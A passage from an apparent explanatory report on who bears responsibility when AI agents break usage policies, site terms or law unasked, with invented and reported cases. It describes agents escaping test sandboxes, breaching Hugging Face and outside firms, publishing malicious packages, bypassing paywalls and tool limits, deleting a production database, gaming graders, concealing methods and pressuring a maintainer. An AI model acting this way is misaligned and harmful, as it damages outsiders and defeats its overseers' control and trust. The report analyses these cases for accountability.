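# Who answers when an AI agent breaks rules that nobody told it to break

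## Agents, the people around them, and the rules each has accepted

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a mail account or a program that runs code, without a person approving each action. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it may send messages, fill in forms, log in to accounts or change files. It can therefore break a rule that nobody told it to break. Someone then has to decide who answers for the violation: the company that trained the model, the business that deployed the agent, the person who typed the request, or nobody. This is difficult because most of the rules were written for people. They depend on what a person did, meant or should have foreseen, and in these cases the person may have done very little.

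Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, counted any AI system with tools that let it act. That is wider than the definition above because it includes systems whose user approves every step. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of responsibility, which get hard when an agent takes a step that no person has reviewed. Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control, and it is disputed whether AI agents share anything with these agents besides the name.

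### How one request becomes many actions

An agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a program that connects the two. The program gives the model the task and a description of the tools. The model outputs a request for one of them, such as a web search. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs its next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it. The loop can run without a person, though a product can include one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user by default to approve each action, but the user can switch that off.

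Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). The study left out runs that start on a schedule or inside another program, where the chains of actions are presumably longer.

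As people get used to Claude Code, they more often let it run without any manual approval. Anthropic found that new users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching for trouble even when they weren't reviewing each step. Among customers who reach the models through Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. Someone who needs ten seconds to judge an action would need nearly three hours to judge a thousand of them.

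About 73% of the actions in that sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible (Anthropic's example is an email to a customer). But 0.8% of nearly a million actions is about 8,000, and Claude classified the actions without being able to see what customers' own systems did before or afterwards. Irreversibility is also a poor measure of rule-breaking, because an agent that reads a file without permission has broken a rule but leaves nothing to reverse.

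The most important distinction for responsibility is between what a user asks for and how the agent does it. Rules against spam, against copying a website's data and against entering other people's computers are nearly all about how, so a user can ask for something proper and never make the decision that breaks the rule. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail web platform within a few months. May the agent use any platform, or does the goal carry limits that the user never spelled out? A human assistant would assume many such limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions, as when an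 agent asked to book a gym class also knocked another person off the waiting list. This is a fair warning, but it can't serve as a test, because if users leave most decisions about execution to the agent, most of what it does is absent from its instructions, and nearly all of that is harmless.

### Who has a contract with whom

An agent can involve up to four parties. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers access to it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Laws and bills often call this company the "developer". The deployer is the business that builds a product on the model or sets the agent to work. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. An outsider is a person or organisation affected by the agent that has no contract with the provider, the deployer or the user, such as a stranger who receives an email from the agent or a company whose server it enters. One party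 can fill two roles. For example, a small firm that buys access to a model and writes the prompts itself is both deployer and user.

The contracts form a chain. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the provider contracts with a "Customer", usually the deployer, and lets it build products for end users. Both may use the model only in line with Anthropic's usage policy, which the terms make part of the contract. But the end users deal with the deployer, which has made the promise to Anthropic and has to pass the rules on to them. People who open their own Claude or ChatGPT account contract directly with the provider. Anthropic's consumer terms are "a contract between you and Anthropic", and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are likewise an agreement between the individual and the company.

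The outsider is not part of this chain. Contract law can give rights to someone who never signed, if the parties meant the contract to benefit that person. Usage policies are meant in large part to protect strangers, but the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers says that there are "no intended third-party beneficiaries" and that nothing in it gives any third party a right to sue. (OpenAI has since issued a newer version, in effect from January 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.) Where a clause like that holds, someone who receives a thousand junk messages from an agent can complain to the provider, which may suspend the customer, but the recipient has no contractual right to force a suspension.

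An outsider that runs a website usually has its own terms. A user or deployer who accepted them has a contract with the site, so the site is no longer an outsider to that party. Often, though, the agent just loaded the page and nobody did anything that looks like accepting the terms.

### Three kinds of rule

An agent's actions can conflict with the provider's usage policy, a site's terms, or the law, and these are binding for different reasons.

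A usage policy is the provider's list of what its customers may do with the model. It binds customers because they agreed to it, and the provider enforces it. Anthropic does this by warning customers or by limiting, suspending or ending their access. Site terms are the conditions a website or platform sets for its users. They also depend on some kind of acceptance, and the site is responsible for enforcing them. The agreement OpenAI offered its business customers includes terms of this kind, because a provider is also a site with data to protect. Under it, customers may not extract data except as the service permits, and may not get around rate limits, which cap how many requests one customer or visitor can make in a given time. Law applies whether or not anyone has accepted it. Depending on the statute, a prosecutor, a regulator or the injured party can invoke it, and an outsider with no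 contract will usually have to start there.

One act can fall under all three, partly because providers write the other two into their own policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its products to break any applicable law or to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Copying a directory against its terms may therefore breach two contracts. The list in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, includes spam and the breach of another's system or property but has no separate item on other sites' terms. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to bypass rate limits, but this refers to the limits on OpenAI's own services. The same act can thus break one provider's policy and arguably not another's. Neither policy settles what the law requires, and OpenAI states that its rules are "no substitute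 for legal requirements".

It is far from clear whether the wording of a usage policy covers what an agent does unasked. Anthropic's current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to the company's products. Under every heading of its universal standards, the list of forbidden conduct begins "This includes using our products or services to", followed by acts such as exploiting vulnerabilities, distributing malware or facilitating spam. This wording describes a person using the product as an instrument. A model that acts on its own initiative is the product itself and isn't, in any ordinary sense, someone who submits inputs.

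Suppose a user asks for a list of possible customers and the agent, unasked, breaks into a competitor's server to get one. Whether the user has used the product "to" gain unauthorised access depends on what "to" means. The user has not if it expresses a purpose, because the purpose was to get a list, but has if it expresses only what the use amounted to. The text gives some support to this broader reading. Anthropic included the word "intentionally" in its ban on bypassing the guardrails of its own products but not in its ban on unauthorised access to other people's systems, and a lawyer would probably argue that the difference matters. However, the access ban refers to getting in "through technical attacks or social engineering", which is an odd description of an agent that types in a password it happened to come across. A neighbouring item on bypassing authentication might fit better, but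 it might not apply either, since entering a correct password doesn't bypass authentication.

Anthropic's rules specifically for agents do not remove the doubt. The examples in its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* come closer to the facts, and include using stored credentials to enter another person's account without authorisation. But they appear under headings such as "Do Not Use Agents for Unauthorized System Access or Manipulation", which still treat the person as the one acting. OpenAI likewise tells its customers what they "may not use ChatGPT agent to" do.

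The drafters could address only people and companies, because a usage policy is part of a contract and a model cannot enter into one. Both providers have tried to narrow the gap by making users responsible for what their agents do, Anthropic in its closing guidelines and OpenAI in its *Service terms* (2026). Such a clause can give the provider somebody to hold to account, but it doesn't mean that the user sent the spam.

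### An invented case

The case that follows is invented. The firm, the directory and the partner do not exist, and the sums are made up.

A firm of 12 people wants more customers, so it asks an agent to book 20 sales meetings in a week. The only limit it sets is that the agent must not spend money. Nobody at the firm requests or approves any of what follows, and nobody outside has tampered with the agent.

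1. The agent mails 4,000 strangers.
2. It copies 60,000 profiles from an online directory whose terms forbid copying, and it does so after meeting a rate limit.
3. It opens a partner firm's customer database with a password that it found in a shared file.

The directory spends 7,000 dollars on its response, and the partner spends 40,000.

The firm is both deployer and user here, and it has a contract with the model's provider. The 4,000 recipients, the directory, the people whose profiles it held, the partner, and the partner's customers have no contract with the provider. The partner may have an agreement with the firm, as firms that work together often do, but we assume that any such agreement does not cover the database.

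The agent kept to its only limit by spending nothing, but it cost two organisations that had not asked for its services a total of 47,000 dollars. Sales staff get requests like this one every week. Only the agent's methods were excessive, as it sent 200 emails and copied 3,000 profiles for every meeting the firm wanted.

This report deliberately leaves two facts open because much may depend on them. The first is whether anyone at the firm ever accepted the directory's terms, for instance by opening an account there. The second is how the partner's password got into a file the agent could read, and who put it there.

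## What counts as a violation nobody asked for

An unprompted violation is an act by an AI agent that breaks a usage policy, a site's terms or the law, and that no person asked for, approved or brought about by tampering with the agent. The definition excludes violations that a user requested and unrequested acts that break no rule. After two days with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* that the model would use almost any trick it knew to reach its goal. His example began with a stray scrollbar in his own software, where an ingenious workaround is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same habit could do harm on somebody else's server.

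### How far an act can lie from the request

Whether anyone asked for a violation is a matter of degree. Suppose an agent copies every profile in an online directory whose terms forbid copying. Each row of this table pairs that act with a different instruction.

| Relation to the request | What the user told the agent | Unprompted? |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | "Copy this directory." | No |
| Obvious means | "I need everyone in this directory in a spreadsheet by tonight." | No |
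| Left open | "Find us some customers." | Yes |
| Forbidden | "Find us some customers, but don't copy from sites that ban it." | Yes |
| Unrelated | "Fix the formatting of this letter." | Yes |

The hardest distinction is between an act that was an obvious means of carrying out the request and one that the request left open. A workable test is whether an ordinary person giving that instruction would have expected the act, if asked beforehand. A user who asks for the whole directory by tonight knows the agent will copy it, and can't later object that they never used the word "copy". But most disputes will be about this distinction, since anyone facing a claim has a reason to say that the agent's methods surprised them. What people expect also changes as they learn what agents do. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had sent emails without permission, according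 to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A business that read this can less plausibly claim to be surprised by an unauthorised email than one that deployed an agent a year earlier.

An act counts as forbidden only if someone with authority over the agent (the user, the deployer or the provider) prohibited it. A website has no such authority, so its ban on copying can make the copying a violation but doesn't by itself mean that the agent disobeyed anyone. If it did, every breach of site terms would count as disobedience, and we couldn't use the category to learn what the people behind the agent had done.

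The scale measures what people contributed to an act, not how bad the act was. In the invented case of the sales firm, all three steps fall under "left open". Mailing strangers comes close to an obvious means of booking sales meetings, but mailing 4,000 of them for 20 meetings does not. Opening the partner's customer database did by far the most damage, but it falls in the same category as copying the directory because the firm's only instruction about limits concerned money.

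Two similar kinds of mishap need separate treatment. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. If the agent then forwards the user's files to the attacker, the attacker asked for the violation and is the obvious culprit, even if the deployer was careless in leaving the agent exposed. The second is plain error. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day has failed at its task, and its user may want a refund, but the agent has broken no policy, site terms or law.

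### Five days of kindness

The best-documented case of unsolicited email comes from the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage that gives AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal. On 22 December 2025 the organisers told ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the full instruction and includes a Claude model's summary of events, which may contain mistakes.

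According to that summary, the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers who had never contacted them. One agent found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reveals the author's email address even when their profile hides it. By Christmas Day the tally had reached 157 acts of kindness, with one confirmed warm reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Rob Pike, who helped create the language Go, replied with an obscenity. Willison traced Pike's message to the project. Gizmodo reported that Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged to Willison that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

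The organisers wanted the agents to do many kind acts for many people within five days. Writing to strangers was an obvious way to do this, since an agent with only a computer can do little else for them. The organisers didn't say how many messages to send or whether to look for addresses that people had hidden. They did count an act only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, which should have kept the number of messages down, but the agents instead checked that each email had been sent.

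The emails irritated the recipients and wasted their time. Which rule the agents broke is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI both list spam in their usage policies, but the main United States statute on spam covers commercial email, and a thank-you note doesn't advertise anything.

On 26 December the organisers banned unsolicited email. The agents complied, but they began preparing contributions to strangers' open-source projects, which the organisers had not thought to ban. The organisers then banned those as well.

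### Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what the company's models did on real websites while its own staff were testing or using them. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
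- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee (a token is a string of characters that works like a password for software)
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool with which the model fetches web pages

In all of them Anthropic was provider, deployer and user at once, so there was no customer to blame.

The case that drew the most attention was a false tip about a murder. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the limits Anthropic had set, under which the model must never log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved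 homicide that contained no description of a suspect. It filled in the police tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, and submitted it without a name.

The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and no investigator had received it. The harm could have been worse, but it still fell on the police department, which had to look into the matter. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators," the department said in a statement, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

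The model that invented a witness to a murder is one of the milder cases on the scale, even though it sounds far out of control. Its task called for made-up activity on live pages that nobody had checked. Anthropic's own assessment was that the model had only been producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Nobody could have predicted this page or this tip, but false entries in real forms were an almost obvious result of the set-up, so the case belongs at the mild end of "left open". Fortune also reported that an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If that model's instructions told it to stop, its act was forbidden.

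In the less publicized cases, the violations were further from what the user asked for. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool hosted by a university for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found a script on the university's server that returned any file requested, used it to get the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. An ordinary researcher who asks for an analysis doesn't expect a break-in, so this was not an obvious means of doing the task. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map.

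During a statistics project, Mythos 5 also queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The details match a case in Georgia that Anthropic confirmed later in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), a staff member had asked for public data, and the model obtained a token from an old version of the agency's website that issued tokens to visitors. It retrieved total vote counts, which the state sells, but no individual voter records. The request did not specify how to get the data.

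Link shorteners raise a different difficulty. A limit built into an agent's own tools comes from the people who run the agent, so getting around it resembles disobedience, even though nobody stated the prohibition. Whether it should count as forbidden depends on whether the limit had a recognisable purpose. A block on certain websites plainly has one, but a cap on the length of web addresses may just be a quirk of the software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the operator of one shortening service, da.gd, noticed the activity and contacted Anthropic.

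Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model can't finish a task as given and works around the obstacle when it should stop. This explanation fits the scale well because persistence produces acts that serve the task, so all of these cases relate to something somebody had requested.

### A deleted database and an uninvited answer

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.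 It used a token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletion.

The volume held the live database and its recent backups. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy and was missing reservations and customer sign-ups until Railway restored the data. The harm fell on PocketOS and on the rental firms, which had a contract with it, but also reached outsiders, the drivers whose bookings had vanished.

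Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a text in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. If those rules were in its instructions, the deletion was forbidden. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* rightly advised readers to take details that came from the chatbot with a grain of salt. A model asked to explain an earlier act produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, not a record of what caused the act. The rules are easier to establish, because anyone with access to the agent's instructions can look them up.

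It is doubtful, however, that this was a violation. PocketOS owned the database and the token, so the agent did not enter someone else's system. Breaking safety rules that a business or its supplier gives an agent is disobedience, since those rules are neither law nor a site's terms. The PocketOS agent went further against its instructions than the agent in Georgia did, but it probably broke fewer rules that an outsider could enforce.

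In the Meta incident of March 2026, an AI agent both overstepped and made an error. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by The Information. The answer was wrong. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) reports that, as a result, sensitive company and user data was open to unauthorized employees for about two hours. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled".

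The engineer asked for an analysis and didn't say what the agent should do with it. The agent posted its answer unprompted, but it is hard to name a policy or law against answering a colleague's question. The bad advice was an error, and the data was exposed only after someone decided to act on it. If the engineer had read the same wrong answer and posted it personally, the data would have been just as exposed, and hardly anyone would have called the agent rogue.

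### When the wrong person asks

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when many people can talk to them. It gave six agents their own virtual computers, email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to such tools, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

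They often succeeded. One researcher, who was not the owner, sent an agent called Ash a secret and then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher twice approved what Ash called the "nuclear" option, it wiped its entire local email set-up. The owner had to reinstall it, and the email was still in the online mailbox. Another non-owner claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but forwarded the whole email containing the number when asked for the email instead.

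These agents acted against their owners' interests, but most of the acts were requested, openly and usually more than once, by someone who had no authority to ask. These cases also differ from hidden instructions, since the researcher who wanted the email gone concealed nothing. The person who made the request is the natural first candidate for responsibility, followed by whoever built an agent that takes orders from anyone. One small incident comes closer to the definition. A non-owner asked an agent called Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner. Doug became suspicious and refused, but while refusing it revealed the owner's private email address, which nobody had asked for.

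Shapira and colleagues found that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and that the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work on their own. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this lack of initiative. The researchers also chose their method to show that failures can happen, and they say they did not try to estimate how often. The study is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026, when newer models show far more initiative. It is still good evidence that an agent's log must show who asked for an act, because an act the owner didn't want and an act nobody asked for can easily look the same afterwards. Shapira and colleagues leave open who is responsible.

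### Why nobody can read a rate off the public record

Two public collections cover such incidents. The AI Incident Database groups press reports under numbered incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could occur. It also labels background information and articles that don't belong. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026), for instance, classes a leak as a hazard because no article reported actual harm.

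Both depend on the accuracy of the press and of their own summaries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, on the Meta agent, reports only what "reporting alleged". The OECD's entry on the same event has an AI-written summary, and its explanation of the label refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta's tool was only similar to OpenClaw. An article about PocketOS stored in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Small errors like these do little harm to a reader who wants to know what kind of thing happened, though they would matter more in a lawsuit.

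A more serious limitation is that neither collection records how often agents run. Suppose the press reports ten violations one year and thirty the next, while the number of agent runs grows from one million to ten million. Reports have tripled, but reported violations per million runs have fallen from ten to three. Without the number of runs, we can't tell from a longer list of incidents whether agents have become more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

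The count of violations is also unreliable. The AI Village emails became news partly because famous programmers received them and complained in public. The police in Philadelphia had a false tip in their records and did not know that it came from an AI model until Anthropic told them. If the recipient can't recognise a violation, no journalist will write about it, and neither collection will contain it. The count can also be too high, because a dramatic story produces dozens of articles about one event.

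Providers are in a better position to count violations. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its review of intrusions during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual outputs. Even that low rate would allow up to 100,000 cases in a billion outputs. Providers don't always disclose a rate, however. As Rijo noted, Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared.

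The public record can establish that a certain kind of event happens. This helps in assigning responsibility because it undermines the defence that nobody could have imagined such an event. After April 2026, a company that leaves a powerful token in a file its coding agent can read will find it hard to say that the danger was unknown.

### The objection that somebody always set it up

One might object that an agent never acts unprompted. It does nothing without a goal and tools. Some person chose the goal, supplied the tools and decided which limits to set, so whatever the agent did next was that person's doing. On this view, companies will gladly use "unprompted" as an excuse.

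The objection is right that somebody always enabled the act. Sage asked the agents for as many acts of kindness as possible and gave them email. Anthropic sent a model to random live websites with a list of prohibitions that omitted forms. Meta's agent could post on a forum, though the engineer wanted only an analysis. In each case a person could have chosen differently, usually without much difficulty. An inquiry therefore can't stop at "the AI did it", and calling a violation unprompted should not clear anyone of responsibility. It means only that no one requested the act.

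But the objection leaves open which enabler should answer, and there are usually several. PocketOS is the clearest example. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss in part to a decision to give an AI agent access to the company's production code. By Crane's account, the agent came across the token in an unrelated file. Leaving a token there is different from deciding to give an agent access, and may not have been a decision at all. He blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it. Railway's system accepted that token for deleting live data, asked for no confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume. Cursor supplied the program that carried out the model's command, and Anthropic trained the model that produced it. Had any one of the four done its part differently, the database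 would probably have survived, so asking who made the deletion possible does not single one out.

The objection also gives the wrong answer when applied to human workers. Someone who hires a removal firm chooses the goal, hands over the keys and says which furniture is fragile. If one of the movers steals a bicycle from the neighbour's garden, nobody thinks the customer asked for the theft. The neighbour can go after the mover, and perhaps the mover's employer. An AI agent can't be pursued in this way, which is a good reason to examine the people around it more closely, but not to treat them as having requested a violation just because they enabled it.

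Enablers differ mostly in what they could have expected and what they could have done about it. The scale helps somewhat in telling them apart. If a request didn't rule out the harmful act, suspicion falls first on its writer, who could have narrowed it. If the request forbade the act, the writer at least tried to prevent it, and it makes sense to look harder at those who built an agent that ignores instructions.

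This help is limited, because instructions are easy to write. Suppose the sales firm in the invented case had added "Don't break any rules" to its request. All three of the agent's steps would then count as forbidden, and the firm would look much more careful. But the shared file would still contain the partner's password, and the agent could still read it.

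## Break-ins during tests and what the models knew

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had attacked outside companies and strangers during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had asked the agents to hack targets prepared for the test, but nobody had asked them to attack anyone else.

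The testers had also switched off protections that customers' agents normally run with, to measure the most a model could do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal". That explains why few people objected beforehand, but a common practice can become careless once models are strong enough to reach real systems.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

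In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

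OpenAI had removed the classifiers, the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking. It also ran the agents without the standing instructions and automatic review of actions that its products have. The agents were still supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers. According to OpenAI, they took passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a company OpenAI does not name and an application someone was running on the cloud service Modal, but OpenAI's own customers lost nothing. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

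The agents were trying to cheat. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store answers to the exercises, and many kept attacking it even when they already had the right flag, because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing. The choice of exercises also contributed to the intrusion. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

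The purpose of a barrier between a hacking test and the internet is obvious, so going around it counts as forbidden on the scale used for the earlier cases, even if no instruction mentioned Hugging Face. OpenAI can fairly say that it tried to prevent this, but it has a weaker defence on what its staff knew. In late May, a team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. After a security alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

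### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and taken public data from the Census Bureau (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). OpenAI said it found no use of the Commission's credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to the Commission's systems.

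The research lab Transluce found a more serious incident, an attempt to hack a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt was crude and failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found agents using other federal and state sites in unintended ways, "sometimes violating explicit usage policies". It could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. Without clear attribution, an agency may have a valid complaint and not know who should receive it.

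By then, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests, according to Fortune (2026). The wiki's operators and users bore the loss, and they again had no connection to the test.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three intrusions, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had again switched off the filters against hacking, though the models had received their usual safety training.

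- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials and several hundred rows of live data, and in one run deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.
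- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, because Anthropic had set it up wrongly. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also entered an outsider's system, changed settings there and read one person's personal information.

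The last case, from January, is the oldest, and Anthropic considers it the least worrying. But it raises the most awkward questions about the company's responsibility, because the model tried to stop and the company's own mistake prevented it.

None of the organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a decent attitude to repairs, but it is not an admission of legal liability, and it doesn't settle Irregular's share of the responsibility.

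### A test with internet access allowed

Agents also took unsanctioned action in a test with no barrier, so a faulty barrier was not the only problem. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

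In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear before that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the break-ins, because agents also broke in during runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

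AISI's choices place these acts under "left open" on the scale, although permission to use the internet is not permission to do anything there. OpenAI's barrier placed its agents' acts under "forbidden". The roles were also divided differently in AISI's case, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI ran it. AISI was therefore closer to the position of a business that buys access to a model, except that such a business can't usually have the filters removed.

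### Why knowledge matters

Whether any of these break-ins violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against unauthorised access to computers, depends partly on mental state. Much of the law grades the same act by what was in the person's mind. Someone who leaves a restaurant with another guest's coat is not a thief if they believe it is their own, but may well be if they know whose it is. Recklessness ranks below knowledge and means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, even if the person was unaware of the risk.

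An agent's written reasoning may help show what it knew when it broke a rule. Current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. Prosecutors rarely have a comparable record of a human suspect's thinking.

Some of what OpenAI's agents wrote would be damning if a person had written it. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as a reason to continue. Another paused because its task did not cover real infrastructure, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". A few declined to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

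When a person hides evidence, that also suggests they knew the act was wrong. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI and that some worked hard to disguise how they had got their answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI, so its account may well be incomplete. AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after somebody challenged them. Anthropic found no concealment by its own models.

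### Three models and two mistakes

An agent that attacks an outsider can be wrong about whether the target is real, or about whether it has permission to attack. Anthropic's three main cases differ in which of these mistakes the agent made.

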